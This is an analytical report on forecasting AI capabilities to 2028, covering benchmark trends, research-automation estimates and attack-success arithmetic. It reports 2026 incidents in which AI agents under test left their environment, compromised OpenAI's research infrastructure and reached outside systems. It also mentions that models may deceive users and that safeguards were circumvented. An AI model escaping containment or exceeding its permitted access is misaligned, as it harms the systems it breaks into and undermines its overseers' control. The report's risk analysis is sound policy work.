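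Several of the limitations match the explanations above. Models struggle with tasks that are hard to verify, and they adapt poorly to a particular workplace. Some interviewees thought AGI would require continual learning, in which a model keeps improving from experience after its release. Others pointed to longer context windows, or methods that quickly adapt a model's weights to one use, as alternatives.

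Reliability is a separate problem. Models sometimes make up facts and state them confidently, and on long tasks even small errors add up. If a system gets each step right 99 percent of the time and never corrects itself, it completes a 100-step job 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, that rises to about 90 percent. A modest gain in reliability can therefore suddenly let a system do much longer jobs. AISI adds that false statements don't always reveal a lack of ability, since training may have rewarded confident answers or the model may be deceiving its users.

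AI systems also struggle in messy settings. In Anthropic's Project Vend, Claude ran a vending machine and failed to make a profit. In AI Village, teams of AI agents worked on open-ended tasks such as raising money for charity. Such experiments tend to reveal surprising weaknesses in systems that do well on tests with clearly defined tasks.

Most of the experts also agreed that AI systems failed to produce original insights of scientific value. Systems built to write scientific papers mostly recycled old ideas or pursued uninteresting ones. AISI suggests watching for signs of progress such as AI-written papers in leading journals and wins in essay competitions with human judges. These are good choices because developers can't train a system to win over human judges as easily as they can train it to raise an automatic score.

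### The nine abilities since 2024

The OECD's ratings cover more kinds of ability than any of the trend lines, but they describe the best systems of November 2024. The table adds the weaknesses the OECD's experts identified at the time and some later evidence, mostly from Hobbs and colleagues, who used information up to October 2025.

| Ability | Level, November 2024 | Main weakness then | Later evidence |
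|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Poor analytical reasoning, made-up facts | Matches people on one translation benchmark; reasons worse in languages with little text |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | No learning from interaction with the world | Beats experts on doctoral-level science questions; still weak at continual learning |
| Creativity | 3 | Language models stayed close to existing human work | Reported proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, with a mathematician; prose still weak |
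| Vision | 3 | Large changes in lighting or objects | Longer tasks involving video and computer screens |
| Problem solving | 2 | Language models too brittle | Gold-medal results in school mathematics and university programming contests in 2025 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Poor evaluation of own knowledge | Claude Fable 5.2 far too unsure of itself when identifying authors |
| Social interaction | 2 | Limited social perception, no body or sense of identity | People still ahead in changing social situations |
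| Manipulation | 2 | Clutter, movement and varied objects | Longer tasks with simulated objects |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Tasks with several steps, work alongside people | People still ahead at physical tasks |

On metacognition, thezvi reports that Fable 5.2 was right 87 percent of the time when it was at least 25 percent confident about who had written a text. AISI's experts worried about the opposite error, confident answers that are wrong. Both errors make the model's stated confidence a poor guide to whether it is right.

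The rating for problem solving became outdated fastest. The OECD's experts considered even an early version of o1 too brittle for level 3, but within a year AI systems reached gold-medal standard in both contests. These results don't automatically justify a higher level, because success on one set of contest problems doesn't show the consistency that the scale requires.

### Four scenarios for 2030

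Hobbs and colleagues used the nine scales to describe four ways AI could develop by 2030. They gave no probabilities, and they concluded from the evidence and their interviews with experts that they could not rule any out.

| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | What still lags | What people have to provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Tasks that take people hours | Robustness and factual reliability | Detailed prompts, context and review |
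| Progress slows | Well-defined tasks that take hours or days; structured reasoning | Interaction with people and services remains limited | Clearly defined tasks, guidance, review of important decisions |
| Progress continues | Many professional digital tasks that take a month | Continual learning, complex real-world situations | General directions and limits |
| Progress accelerates | Cognitive work at or above human level, towards broad goals | Most robots, unless built for one role | Collaboration where necessary |

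Read from top to bottom, the scenarios imply that AI advances first in knowledge and structured reasoning, then in long digital projects. Continual learning holds AI back even if rapid progress continues, and most robots still lag behind people even in the fastest scenario. This order fits all four explanations reasonably well, so it doesn't help us choose between them.

Hobbs and colleagues also describe eight variations, some of which allow for more uneven progress. They include "Forgetful AI", "Socially-Limited AI" and "Digital-Only AI". These are more useful to a regulator than the four main scenarios because they separate abilities that advance together in the main scenarios.

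Progress in software has already exceeded the first scenario, which assumed a plateau at about the 2025 level. METR estimates Mythos's 50 percent time horizon at 16 hours or more, which is at least two working days and roughly the level projected for 2030 in the second scenario. Under the earlier extrapolations, AI would complete month-long software tasks between 2027 and 2029, sooner than in the third scenario. There has been no comparable progress in physical work. An official could sensibly plan for the third or fourth scenario when writing rules about hacking and still use the second for household robots.

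### When lagging abilities catch up

Predictions about what AI will remain bad at have a poor record. thezvi argues that AI will gain abilities nobody considered in advance, and that anyone with a fixed list of what it will do "is reasoning from a bad premise." Substantial evidence supports this view. ARC Prize designed its puzzles and games to be easy for people and hard for AI, and AI passed the human average on ARC-AGI-2 within two years. AISI judged that people did better than AI on tasks longer than a few hours when METR's doubling time was still seven months, but by 2026 the best models were completing many software tasks longer than that. Most of AISI's experts agreed that AI lacked original insight, which looks much less certain after November's mathematics.

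But nearly all of these reversals came in work that a computer can check. Over the same period, AI has improved much less at learning on the job and at housework. Even thezvi, who is unlikely to underrate AI, still thinks its prose is poor. People also tend to forget the barriers that haven't fallen, so a list of overtaken predictions exaggerates how quickly the remaining predictions will fail.

A new model can improve in one ability while getting worse in others. thezvi judged GPT-6.2 Astra to be more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways, and he kept using an older Claude model for most of his work. A regulator who checks only whether the newest model improved overall could miss gains or losses in particular abilities.

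How long a weakness lasts therefore depends largely on its cause. If AI is bad at a task only because nobody has trained it for that task, and a computer can check the work, training may remove the weakness within months. Weaknesses that come from slow feedback or scarce records should shrink more gradually. AI still can't learn on the job after two years of rapid progress elsewhere, but a single better method could change that and improve many lagging abilities together. Exempting a system from a safety rule because it can't yet learn on the job would be risky.

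## From test results to real work and real harm

The official wants her rule to prevent real harm, but AI test results can mislead her in either direction. Real jobs are messier than test tasks, so a high score may overstate what a system can do at work. A score can also understate the danger, because an attacker may have better software, more money and more attempts than the testers had.

### OpenAI's data on its own research

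In September 2026, OpenAI published figures on how often AI agents complete the tasks its research staff give them, and it updated them on 18 November. OpenAI estimates that in October, agents working on their own completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. The odds of success in both groups doubled roughly every four or five months, so progress on this real work was also fast.

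Success depended heavily on the kind of work. For August to October, TechRadar reports success rates of 69 percent for communication, 58 percent for analysis and 43 percent for building research infrastructure. The table shows rates for some narrower tasks. Two of the figures, for technical questions and for building environments, come from a Russian press report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

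| Task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for running finished models | 25% |

OpenAI explained in September that an AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded by searching researchers' sessions for evidence of how each task turned out. The company left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. It estimated how long a person would have needed, whereas METR times people on many of its tasks. The November update changed the method somewhat, so the two sets of figures may not be strictly comparable.

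Leaving out uncertain outcomes could change the success rate a lot. Suppose the classifier could not classify 20 of every 100 tasks and judged 46 percent of the other 80 successful. The true rate would be 37 percent if all the uncertain tasks had failed and 57 percent if all had succeeded. The uncertain tasks may be more likely to have failed, since TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

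OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate. If half of an agent's tasks were monitoring and half were writing code for running models, its overall success rate would be 52 percent. If monitoring rose to 70 percent of its tasks, the rate would rise to 63 percent even though the agent had not improved. Changes in delegation could also hide real improvement, because people tend to give a better agent harder work.

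An agent that fails more than half the time can still be worth using if its work is quick to check. On a three-hour task with a 46 percent success rate, an agent saves the researcher about 1.4 hours on average, before she checks the result. If checking takes 15 minutes, she still saves more than an hour, but if it takes two hours, doing the task herself would be faster.

OpenAI's researchers clearly value the agents. The median researcher used about $2,400 worth a day in October at the company's list prices. In a survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent said they would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount to keep the agents for three months. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) adds that 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer equipped with a model from 2024. These choices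 were hypothetical, and the respondents work for the company that sells the agents, but their answers still suggest that the agents are useful.

### Two papers that the experts rejected

OpenAI's figures cover tasks that researchers chose to hand over. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, reports a test of something closer to a researcher's whole job. A group at Princeton, working with colleagues at AISI and elsewhere, asked the researchers who wrote two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions, then gave those questions to AI agents, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have seen the answers in training or found them online.

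The original authors reviewed the agents' two papers and firmly rejected both. They were impressed by some of the agents' early ideas, but the agents soon dropped these after trying them on poor or artificial data. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day. When their own AI reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats and carried on in the same direction. Both agents stopped with hours left and more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

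Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach, which they had spent months on. But over a hundred hours of work on the agents' logs revealed the same failures in both runs, so the rejections probably weren't just a matter of taste.

### Naam's case against benchmark forecasts

Naam argues that data from inside AI companies show that forecasters have badly overestimated the length of task AI can handle. He calculates 80 percent time horizons of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faults in the agents' tools. Estimates based on benchmarks are roughly six hours (41 times Google's figure) and nine hours (33 times OpenAI's). He puts the error in the original AI 2027 scenario at more than a hundredfold.

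Those six to nine hours are an estimate from the rule of thumb for converting capability-index scores into horizons, not a measurement. METR did measure a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos, which is about 12 times OpenAI's figure and 21 times Google's. Mythos is older than the models OpenAI's staff were using in October, so a measurement of the newest models would probably show a wider gap.

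The tasks are also very different. METR scores all its tasks automatically, which Witkin lists first among the ways they differ from real work. Lee points out that tasks in a workplace depend on other tasks and other people, that it may be unclear what needs doing, and that colleagues can disagree about whether somebody did it well. Large gaps in time horizon between two kinds of task are normal. METR (2026) reports that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software and research tasks. Naam's gap is no larger than that, so both of his numbers could be right for the tasks they describe.

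Differences in how fast people work could explain much of the rest of the gap, because the people METR timed for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* knew their field but were new to each project. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* suggests that people who know the project might be more than twice as fast, and Naam mentions an estimate of up to ten times. If the 16 minutes from OpenAI's classifier are for people who know the project, they could correspond to as much as 2 hours 40 minutes on METR's scale, close to the measured value for Mythos. This would explain none of the gap if the 16 minutes are for newcomers.

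The success criteria also differ. METR's programs check a result against fixed requirements, while OpenAI's classifier infers from a session whether the researcher got what she wanted. A half-finished answer to a vague request might count as a failure even if it was useful. However, 80 percent is a lenient standard for a lot of real work, which often requires success rates of 95 percent or more, according to Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI*.

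Naam also claims that real horizons are growing much more slowly than the forecasts imply. OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. The calculation below treats the two groups of tasks as jobs of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of their time ranges, and draws METR's S-curve through the two rates.

| Horizon at OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
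| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The 80 percent horizon hardly changed, as Naam says, but the 50 percent horizon doubled about every five months, faster than METR's average since 2019. If the curve is right, the agents got much better at long tasks but kept failing at many short ones. The 80 percent figures are very sensitive to small changes in the success rates, because neither group of tasks had a rate near 80 percent. If the October rate for the longer tasks had been 33 percent instead of 35, the 80 percent horizon would have been 24 minutes.

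So Naam is right that an AI with a horizon of several hours can't be expected to do several hours of a company's work dependably. His claim that the benchmark charts are misleading about the rate of growth is much weaker, because it depends on the success rate he chose. We also can't tell from short horizons whether agents speed up research as a whole. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. METR's review of Anthropic, according to Infobae, instead found models improving 1.9 times as fast as before and attributed most of the speed-up to AI.

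The official should be careful about applying Naam's correction to her own subject. If she divided every forecast by 33, she would be assuming that breaking into a network is like handling a vague request from a colleague. A break-in is more like METR's tasks, since the goal is clear and the attacker knows at once whether he has succeeded. He can also tolerate many failures.

### Harm as a chain of steps

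A catastrophic attack usually requires several things to go right. Someone attacking a power company, for example, might have to find a way into its network, gain wider access, reach the systems that control the equipment, avoid detection and then cause lasting damage. If the steps are independent, the chance that the whole attack succeeds is the product of the chances at each step:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

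With a 50 percent chance of success at each of the five steps, the whole attack succeeds about 3 percent of the time. If each chance rises to 80 percent, the attack succeeds about 33 percent of the time, so a 60 percent increase at each step makes the whole attack about ten times as likely to succeed. The table shows the same calculation for other values and for an attack with 32 steps.

| Success at each step | Five steps | 32 steps |
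|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | Almost 0% |
| 60% | 8% | Almost 0% |
| 70% | 17% | Almost 0% |
| 80% | 33% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 59% | 3% |
| 95% | 77% | 19% |
| 98% | 90% | 52% |

Steady progress on each step can therefore look harmless for years and then quickly become dangerous, especially when the chain is long. A regulator who waits for successful attacks before acting would see almost none until each step was nearly reliable.

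A single weak step can also make the whole sequence likely to fail. Suppose an AI system gives an attacker a 95 percent chance of success at each of four steps and a 5 percent chance at the fifth. The attack then succeeds 4 percent of the time. If a new model raises the chance at the fifth step to 60 percent, the attack succeeds 49 percent of the time, and tests of the other four steps would not detect the change. It therefore makes sense for the official to spend most of her testing budget on whichever step AI is worst at.

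### Laboratory skills

In biology, a result on one step can be far from a result on the whole chain. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes a study in which people without a scientific background wrote instructions for recovering a virus in the laboratory. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times higher odds of writing feasible instructions than those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). For example, if 20 percent of the internet group had succeeded, about 54 percent of the group with AI would have. AISI also found that models were up to 90 percent better than human experts at helping people troubleshoot laboratory work.

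Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a series of laboratory tasks with or without AI models from mid-2025. Of those with AI, 5.2 percent completed the whole series, compared with 6.6 percent of those without it. Anyone who had seen only the results on written instructions would have expected AI to help a lot.

Both results can be true. A novice with good instructions must still handle tiny volumes of liquid, keep samples free of contamination and notice when something has gone wrong. If the novice usually fails at one of these tasks, better instructions barely change the outcome.

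But the trial was too small to rule out that AI helps. About four people succeeded in one group and five in the other, so a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from about 0.2 to 2.8. That is consistent with AI nearly tripling a novice's chance of success or cutting it by four-fifths. Reliably detecting a doubling from 6 to 12 percent would take about 350 people in each group.

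The chain calculation shows why such trials miss modest effects. If novices succeed at each of five steps 55 percent of the time, about 5 percent complete them all. If AI raised the success rate at each step to 60 percent, about 8 percent would finish. In a group of 77, that is six people instead of four, a difference that could easily be luck. Measuring success at every step as well as at the end gives a better chance of noticing an improvement early.

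The trial's age is a bigger problem for a rule that binds companies from 2028. Frontier models have improved a lot since mid-2025, so the trial can't show how much GPT-6 Astra would help a novice. It is still good evidence that a model can beat experts on written tests without making a novice competent in the lab, which is a reason to repeat it with newer models.

### Attacks on computer networks

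AI faces fewer practical obstacles in hacking because every step happens on a computer. AISI found that models' success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from just over 10 percent in early 2024 to 50 percent in 2025. In 2025, AISI tested the first model able to complete tasks that normally require more than ten years of experience.

Like METR, AISI measures the length of these tasks at a 50 percent success rate, but it uses experts' estimates of how long they take humans. The length of task that models could complete rose from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour in mid-2025, doubling about every eight months. AISI calls eight months an upper bound, so the true doubling time may be shorter.

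Starting at one hour in the middle of 2025, the length of tasks AI can complete would reach about 13 hours by the start of 2028 if it doubled every eight months. If it doubled every 3.6 months, the fast estimate for METR's software tasks, it would reach about 320 hours, or nearly two months of full-time work. AISI's figures stop in October 2025, so the official can't use them to tell which rate is closer.

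Tests of isolated tasks also don't measure how hard it is to carry out a whole attack. AISI has therefore built a practice network, or cyber range, in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. By the calculation above, a system with one try at each step and a 90 percent chance of completing it would finish the attack only about 3 percent of the time. With a 98 percent chance at each step, it would finish about half the time. Counting completed steps gives a regulator some warning, because it shows a system's progress long before the system can finish the attack.

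Tests on a practice network can overstate the danger if nobody is defending it. In a real company, staff may notice an intruder and lock them out, or may already have replaced the weak software. But tests can also miss abilities a model already has. AISI says it may generally underestimate what models can do. In late 2024, the average success rate on the programming benchmark SWE-bench was almost 40 percent higher with the best outside software for running models than with the best model in a basic setup. An attacker can add such software after a regulator has finished testing.

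### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026, AI agents broke into real systems while their developers were testing them. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google’s most ambitious AI model yet* reports that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic used unexpectedly dangerous tactics to get into other companies' systems. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* adds that OpenAI's models left their test environment and reached platforms on the open internet.

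On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training. It then restored the service with tighter restrictions and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

These incidents show that the skills models display in hacking tests can work against real systems. To estimate how often an attack would succeed, we would also need to know how many systems the agents tried and how well defended those systems were. The official had planned to impose duties on companies that offer dangerous systems to the public, but these agents did damage during testing, before such duties would have applied. Her rule therefore needs to cover how companies contain models during training and testing.

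### Intent, defences and dependence

The chain calculation gives the chance that an attempted attack succeeds, but it does not estimate how many people will try. If there is one serious attempt every ten years, we should expect a catastrophe about once every 320 years at a 3 percent chance of success, and about once every 30 years at 33 percent. The risk rises further if AI also makes an attack look feasible to more people. The incidents of 2026 complicate this estimate because the break-ins could happen without anyone intending them.

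An attacker can often retry a failed step. If each attempt has a 50 percent chance of success, two independent attempts raise the chance of completing a step to 75 percent. A five-step attack then succeeds 24 percent of the time instead of 3 percent, without any improvement in the AI. Retries on a computer take little time or effort unless they alert the defenders. In a laboratory, each retry may use up weeks of work and materials that are hard to replace.

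Defences also lower an attack's chance of success, even if they affect only one step. If an attacker has an 80 percent chance at each of five steps and defenders cut one of them to 10 percent, the whole attack succeeds 4 percent of the time instead of 33 percent. This works only if the attacker has no way round that step. Companies also try to stop their models from helping attackers, with mixed results. For two models released six months apart, AISI needed 40 times as much expert effort to get round one's safeguards as the other's, but it found weaknesses in every system it tested.

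Finally, the steps are rarely independent. A system that can find a way into a network is probably also good at gaining wider access once inside. In the extreme case, a system that succeeds at one step succeeds at all of them. Five steps with a 50 percent chance of success each would then have a 50 percent chance overall, compared with 3 percent if they were independent. Raising each step to 80 percent would raise the overall chance to 80 percent. The danger would therefore arrive earlier and more gradually than the simple calculation suggests.

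Dependence between steps can also make an attack harder. A noisy break-in may alert the defenders, which makes every later step harder. The official can test which effect is stronger by having systems attack a whole practice network many times, with defenders present. If they complete the attack more often than their success rates on the separate steps would predict, she should treat forecasts based on multiplying those rates as underestimating the risk.

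## What could speed up or slow down progress

Extending a trend to 2028 assumes that its causes will continue at the same rate. AI has improved because developers used more computing power, found better algorithms and spent more on data and staff. Lately they have also used AI to do some of the research. Shortages of money, chips or electricity could slow progress, while AI research automation (using AI systems to develop better ones) could speed it up.

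### Computing power and better algorithms

The computing power that developers use for their largest training runs has been growing at least fourfold a year. Better algorithms add to this by getting the same result from less computation. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others, estimates that the computation needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. The estimate is based on results from models from 2012 to 2023.

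Halving the required computing power every eight months makes algorithms 2.8 times as efficient each year. At the two ends of the interval, the yearly gain is 1.8-fold or 5.3-fold. Forecasters multiply this gain by the growth in computing power to calculate the growth in "effective compute". If computing power grows fourfold a year, effective compute grows 7-fold to 21-fold a year, or about 50-fold to 450-fold over two years.

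The wide range matters little for a trend forecast while computing power and algorithms both keep improving at their current pace, because the capability index already reflects their combined effect. It matters more if one of them stops improving. If ability rises by the same amount each time effective compute doubles, better algorithms account for 30 to 55 percent of progress. The index would then rise by 4 to 8 points a year instead of 14 if computing power stopped growing. The rise may be even smaller, since researchers need computing power for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. The study also covers the years before reasoning models, so its rate may no longer hold.

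Part of the recent speed-up could be temporary. Reasoning models get much of their ability from reinforcement learning, which at first used only a small share of developers' computing power. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises a developer's total computing use by only 9 percent if that share is 1 percent, but makes the total 5.5 times as large if the share is 50 percent. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* therefore forecast that time horizons would grow more slowly from 2026 or 2027. The capability index showed no sign of a slowdown by September 2026.

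### Money, chips and power

Developers need ever more money to keep adding computing power. If chips do 40 percent more computation per dollar each year, a company that triples its computing power every year must spend 2.1 times as much as the year before. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion now would be followed in five years by one that costs $45 billion.

Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. Some of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total. Anthropic has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so total growth would speed up even if neither company grew faster than before. Todd notes that revenue pays for more computing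 power, which makes better models, which bring in more revenue. But growth has to slow well within three years, because an industry that earned $50 billion and grew eightfold a year would by then be earning about $26 trillion, nearly as much as the output of the whole US economy.

Chips and electricity take longer to obtain than money, because chip factories, power stations and grid connections take years to build. If computing power triples every year and chips do 40 percent more computation per unit of energy each year, the electricity needed grows 21-fold in four years. A company that started with a 100-megawatt data centre would then need about 2,100 megawatts, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors.

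These shortages are more likely to slow progress after 2028 than before it, since most of the data centres that will train models in 2027 must already be under construction. An official writing a rule for 2028 shouldn't count on the shortages to keep AI below a dangerous level, though she has more reason to include a slowdown in a forecast for 2032.

### Speeding up part of the research

AI can also speed up progress by doing AI research, but the work it can't do limits the gain. Suppose AI speeds up 60 percent of the work tenfold and leaves the other 40 percent unchanged. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 6 days for the first part and 40 for the second, so the whole goes about 2.2 times faster:

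1 / (0.4 + 0.6 / 10) = 2.17

If AI did its 60 percent of the work instantly, the project would still take 40 days, making it only 2.5 times faster. Extending the tenfold speed-up to 80 percent of the work would make the project 3.6 times faster. Forecasters can therefore learn more from the share of research that AI can do than from how fast it does the easy parts.

The calculation assumes that every project needs the same mix of work as before, but researchers may do more of the work that AI speeds up. METR's Thomas Kwa studied this in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (2026). Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helped them only with coding. If every project still needed the same mix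 of work, code output could at most have doubled. It rose eightfold, so researchers must be using more code for each piece of research.

He therefore used a standard economic formula in which coding can partly replace other work:

U = Mˢ

If code output grows 8-fold and researchers used to spend half their time coding, the formula gives a 2.8-fold increase in a researcher's total output. More elaborate versions of the formula gave increases of 2.3-fold to 2.9-fold.

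Lines of code are a poor measure of research, though. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, ten developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Adjusting for this lowers Kwa's estimate to between 1.8 and 2.1. Researchers may also use AI to produce a lot of barely useful code that they would not have written by hand. Kwa still thinks coding agents have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Others at METR disagree, and only Claude has checked his mathematics.

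More productive researchers don't speed up progress by the same factor, because they also need computing power for experiments. Kwa borrows a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

speed-up of research = (speed-up of labour)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45

If computing power stays the same, making researchers 2.8 times as productive speeds up research only 1.8 times. Doubling the speed of research would require making them 3.5 times as productive. If computing power triples every year, as Kwa assumes, that growth increases research input 1.6-fold a year without any help from AI.

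### When progress feeds itself

Better AI could speed up research, which would produce better AI sooner, and so on. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Whether such a loop accelerates or fades depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Economists have a standard model of growth through research that makes the condition precise:

g = c × R^λ / A^θ

Here, A is the quality of AI software, g is its yearly growth rate, R is the amount of research effort, and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) gives the returns to effort. It is usually below 1, because researchers get in each other's way and repeat each other's work. The exponent θ (theta) describes how much harder the software becomes to improve as it gets better.

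While people do the research, R depends on hiring, and the growth rate falls unless a company keeps adding researchers. Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Software that is twice as good does twice as much research, so R grows in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R gives

g = c × A^(λ − θ)

Progress then accelerates by itself only if λ is larger than θ, meaning that the returns to research effort outweigh the rising difficulty of new ideas. If λ is 0.6 and θ is 0.4, the growth rate rises by 58 percent each time the software becomes ten times better. If the values are swapped, the growth rate falls by 37 percent each time, so AI keeps improving but more and more slowly.

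The need for experiments makes the condition harder to meet. With Greenblatt's exponent for labour and a fixed number of chips, research effort grows only as A^0.55, so the condition becomes 0.55 × λ > θ. If λ is 0.6 and θ is 0.4, the left side is only 0.33, and a loop that would have accelerated without the need for experiments fades instead.

Nobody knows these exponents for AI research well enough to settle the matter. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham (July 2026), discusses a model of whether feedback could be strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself, according to METR's *Notes*. Progress could still be fast with a weak feedback loop. Kwa points out that computing power and AI's help to researchers are both growing exponentially, which can sustain exponential progress for as long as it lasts. The strength of the loop would determine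 what happened once computing power stopped growing.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence on how much AI already speeds up research comes from one company, Anthropic. METR's staff had access to its internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team had about two and a half full-time people and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

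Anthropic's models improved an estimated 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, measured on the company's own version of the capability index (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate changes a good deal with the choice of data, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models since October 2025 | 1.9 (interval 1.5–2.8) |
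| The same, with other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

Much of the evidence that AI progress is speeding up comes from unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that a company document for Haiku 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.7, and that METR got a higher figure because it included newer, still-internal models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see one jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. A regulator who relies on published scores may therefore notice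 a speed-up months late.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up in AI development. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80 percent, and that other causes played a large part in late 2025. People still run the research. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR understands that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without help, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggest it could soon.

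Anthropic employees who used the best internal model reported much larger gains, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. By Greenblatt's formula, a true 12-fold gain would speed up research nearly fourfold, twice as much as METR measured. METR treated these answers, which came from informal polls, as very weak evidence. In its 2025 trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. In April, when Anthropic employees reported a fourfold gain, Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that AI was very probably not as useful as having everyone work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking.

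METR's 80 percent figure is much harder to check than its 1.9 figure because Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but its view changed several times as more data came in, and it isn't confident in the conclusion. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would help competitors go faster too.

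METR takes no payment for this kind of work, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of the team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. It also reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. None of this gives much reason to doubt METR's honesty, but outsiders have to take its central judgement on trust. A government with the power to demand documents would not have to, and thezvi passes on Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

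### A superhuman AI researcher in 2027?

Five days after METR published its assessment, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They call the assessment the biggest single influence on their new forecast. METR's figure is a 1.9-fold speedup in progress, and they assume that AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra 0.9, so they use a speedup of about 1.7-fold from AI alone.

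Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's forecasts changed a lot between August and November 2026. In August, their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecast when an easier milestone would be reached, an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Halstead's January 2029 and Lifland's January 2030. They also estimated that the world was moving 70 to 90 percent as fast as their AI 2027 scenario. In November they estimated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

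The November forecast draws on six methods.

| Method | How it works | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Extends the recent pace of progress in a straight line, with no further speed-up | July or September 2027 |
| Labour gains | Extends people's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Extends the shares of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
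| Gain per index point | Extends the growing benefit to software research from each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | Assumes that better software alone can sustain the feedback loop | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered simulations | Keeps only the simulated futures in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026 | February 2027 |

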